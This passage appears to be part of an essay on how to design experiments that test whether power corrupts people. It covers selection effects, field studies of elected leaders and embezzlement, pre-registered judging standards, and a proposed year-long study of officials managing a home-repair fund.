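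Testing a condition at two levels can show that it affects behaviour, but not how people behave at levels between or beyond those two. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of officials accept a bribe of $10, 3 per cent accept $100, 4 per cent accept $1,000 and 5 per cent accept $10,000. Extending the pattern gives 6 per cent at $100,000, but the true figure might be 60 per cent if $100,000 is enough to buy a house.

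A smooth pattern for a group can also hide sudden changes in individuals. In the threshold model of cheating, each person refuses every offer up to some amount and accepts every offer above it. If 100 people have thresholds spread evenly between $1,000 and $100,000, the share who accept will rise steadily with the size of the offer, even though each person switches abruptly. To find a person's threshold, researchers have to make that person several offers.

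### Who ends up with power

Suppose 100 of a town's 1,000 citizens are corrupt. Half of the corrupt citizens seek office, perhaps because they expect to profit, but only a tenth of the honest ones do. That makes 50 corrupt candidates and 90 honest ones. If the town picks officeholders from these candidates by lot, about 36 per cent of them will be corrupt, compared with 10 per cent of citizens, even though power hasn't changed anyone.

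Selection can also favour decent people. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Effect of Local Elections on Embezzlement in Burkina Faso* describes an experiment with 472 groups of five villagers. Some groups elected a leader after a short discussion, and others chose one by lot. The leader then privately divided about $20 between a personal pile and one for the whole group. Elected leaders had been more generous when researchers asked beforehand whether they would give up their own money for the group. Elections reduced embezzlement when the group knew how much money there was, but electing these apparently kinder people made no significant difference when the leader could hide the amount.

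Field experiments can test an institution without testing what power does to a person. *Do Elected Councils Improve Governance?* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013) reports a field experiment in 500 Afghan villages. Aid reached the right people more often where elected councils managed it. Where it wasn't clear whether the council or the customary leaders were responsible, creating a council increased embezzlement. A village with a council has different people in charge as well as different rules, so the experiment doesn't show how any one villager would have changed.

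Assigning an office by lot removes the problem of selection, at least among those who take part, but real posts are rarely filled this way. *Learning to Manage and Managing to Learn* reports one case, a Chinese secondary school where students received classroom leadership positions at random. Serving raised their test scores and political popularity, made them more likely to take the initiative, and affected their beliefs about what determines success. These results don't show whether the student leaders treated their classmates fairly. The change in beliefs may still matter, since someone who comes to think that success is mostly earned may feel they owe less to people who haven't succeeded.

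Assigning power by lottery among volunteers shows how it affects people who want it, which is what a government needs to know when choosing between candidates for minister. Testing a claim about most people's values requires a lottery among all citizens, which would show how power affects people in general. Even then, some would refuse to serve, and they might be the people whom power would have changed least.

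Comparing the same people before and after they take office doesn't require a lottery, and it reduces the effect of lasting differences between people. But an ambitious official may be on her best behaviour just before a promotion, which would exaggerate any decline afterwards. Her behaviour may also change because she gets older, moves house or makes new friends. Researchers can address some of these problems by comparing people who narrowly won an election with people who narrowly lost. Both groups wanted the job, though, so researchers learn little from this about people who would never want it.

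### Fixing the score in advance

Suppose a minister becomes less honest in office but more generous to the poor. Researchers who chose which value to report after seeing the results could make her look better or worse without saying anything false. To prevent this, before anyone takes office they should publish which value they will measure, which change in circumstances they are studying, what baseline they will use, who will judge, and how large a decline would count as a failure.

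The earlier self, the later self and the people affected can all judge, but each needs help. The earlier self should state a standard before learning whether they will have power, as participants in the Swiss experiment did.

A person who has gained power has met situations that their earlier self couldn't foresee, but power may have affected their judgment. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, leaders judged dilemmas unrelated to the money they controlled, such as whether a doctor should give a suffering patient an overdose of painkillers. Leaders with three followers scored an estimated 6.6 points lower on a measure of principled reasoning than leaders with one. The average score was 39. If this effect is real, a powerful person's approval of their own conduct is partly a result of the power whose effects are under study.

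The people affected may not know what happened to them. In Burkina Faso, members of groups with an elected leader underestimated embezzlement by about 20 per cent when they couldn't see the total. Innovations for Poverty Action concludes that elections had made them too trusting. So those affected should see the full accounts before giving an anonymous rating.

When a lottery decides who gets power, the people who weren't picked can also act as judges. *Types of Class Cadre Positions and Student Popularity*, a registered trial, matches eligible students in pairs and randomly picks one of each pair to serve in a class post. The two students start out similar and both grow older, but only one holds the post. If both members of many such pairs later judged the same decisions, a consistent difference between those who served and those who didn't would probably be due to holding office. This would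 help separate the effect of power from that of growing up, which the earlier self's judgment can't do.

Averaging the ratings would be misleading. If the earlier self rates a decision 3 out of 10 and the later self rates it 8, it matters a great deal whether the people affected rate it 2 or 9.

### A year in charge of a repair fund

A study could combine these ideas by recruiting 400 officials from audited town offices who are willing to run a small home-repair fund in their spare time. Researchers would pair officials with similar audit records and similar enthusiasm for the job, then randomly choose one from each pair. Each of the 200 chosen would receive $1,000 a month to divide among ten households, and could keep some of it as payment for their work. Before the selection, all 400 would write down how much a responsible manager would keep.

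The researchers then vary three conditions from month to month:

- **Stakes:** the manager can keep up to $5, $50 or $500.
- **Power:** the manager either can or can't exclude a household from the next month's grants without giving a reason.
- **Accountability:** the households see either the full accounts or only their own grant.

That makes twelve combinations (3 × 2 × 2), and each manager faces all of them over a year in random order. The random order would help researchers detect whether a month of power affects conduct in the next month. They record payments under code numbers and promise never to identify a manager, so that months with closed accounts are private.

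The study tests fairness with other people's money, and a manager fails by keeping more than their own written standard allowed. Managers and their partners keep their usual jobs, where auditors still check them, so the study can also show whether running the fund changes how managers treat permit applicants. At the end of the year, the managers, partners and households all rate the same anonymous decisions, using the full accounts.

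The grants would cost $2.4 million. They are extra money, so a cheated household would be no worse off than without the study, though it would have less than it should. The households would have to agree to this, which might make managers feel less guilty about cheating them. That drawback is hard to avoid without deceiving someone.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| No manager ever keeps more than they said they should | Fairness in such volunteers survives secrecy and petty power when up to $500 is at stake |
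| Managers take steadily more as the limit rises | Temptation wears fairness down gradually; a forecast for $600 would be reasonable, but not one for $5 million |
| Many managers are fair at $50 and take nearly everything at $500 | Many people have a threshold between the two, so good conduct over small sums is a poor guide to conduct over large ones |
| Managers take more only when the accounts are closed | Much of their fairness depended on exposure, and open accounts would protect households |
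| Managers take more only when they can exclude households | The households' freedom to object was restraining them |
| Managers with better audit records hold up no better than the rest | Ordinary conduct doesn't help to pick out who can be trusted with the fund |
| Managers approve of decisions that their partners and the households condemn | Power has changed the managers' standards, and perhaps their conduct too |

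Several of these could be true together. Even the first result would be consistent with up to about 1.5 per cent of such volunteers failing. That estimate is based on the 200 managers rather than their 2,400 monthly decisions, which is safer because one person's decisions aren't independent of each other.

Managers might also keep less than they said they would. Someone who thought $50 a month was fair payment might stop taking it after seeing the damp in a child's bedroom. If that happened often, even when the accounts were closed to inspection, it would be evidence that responsibility for other people can strengthen a value. Researchers could then check whether the effect depended on visiting the homes by giving half the managers only a spreadsheet.
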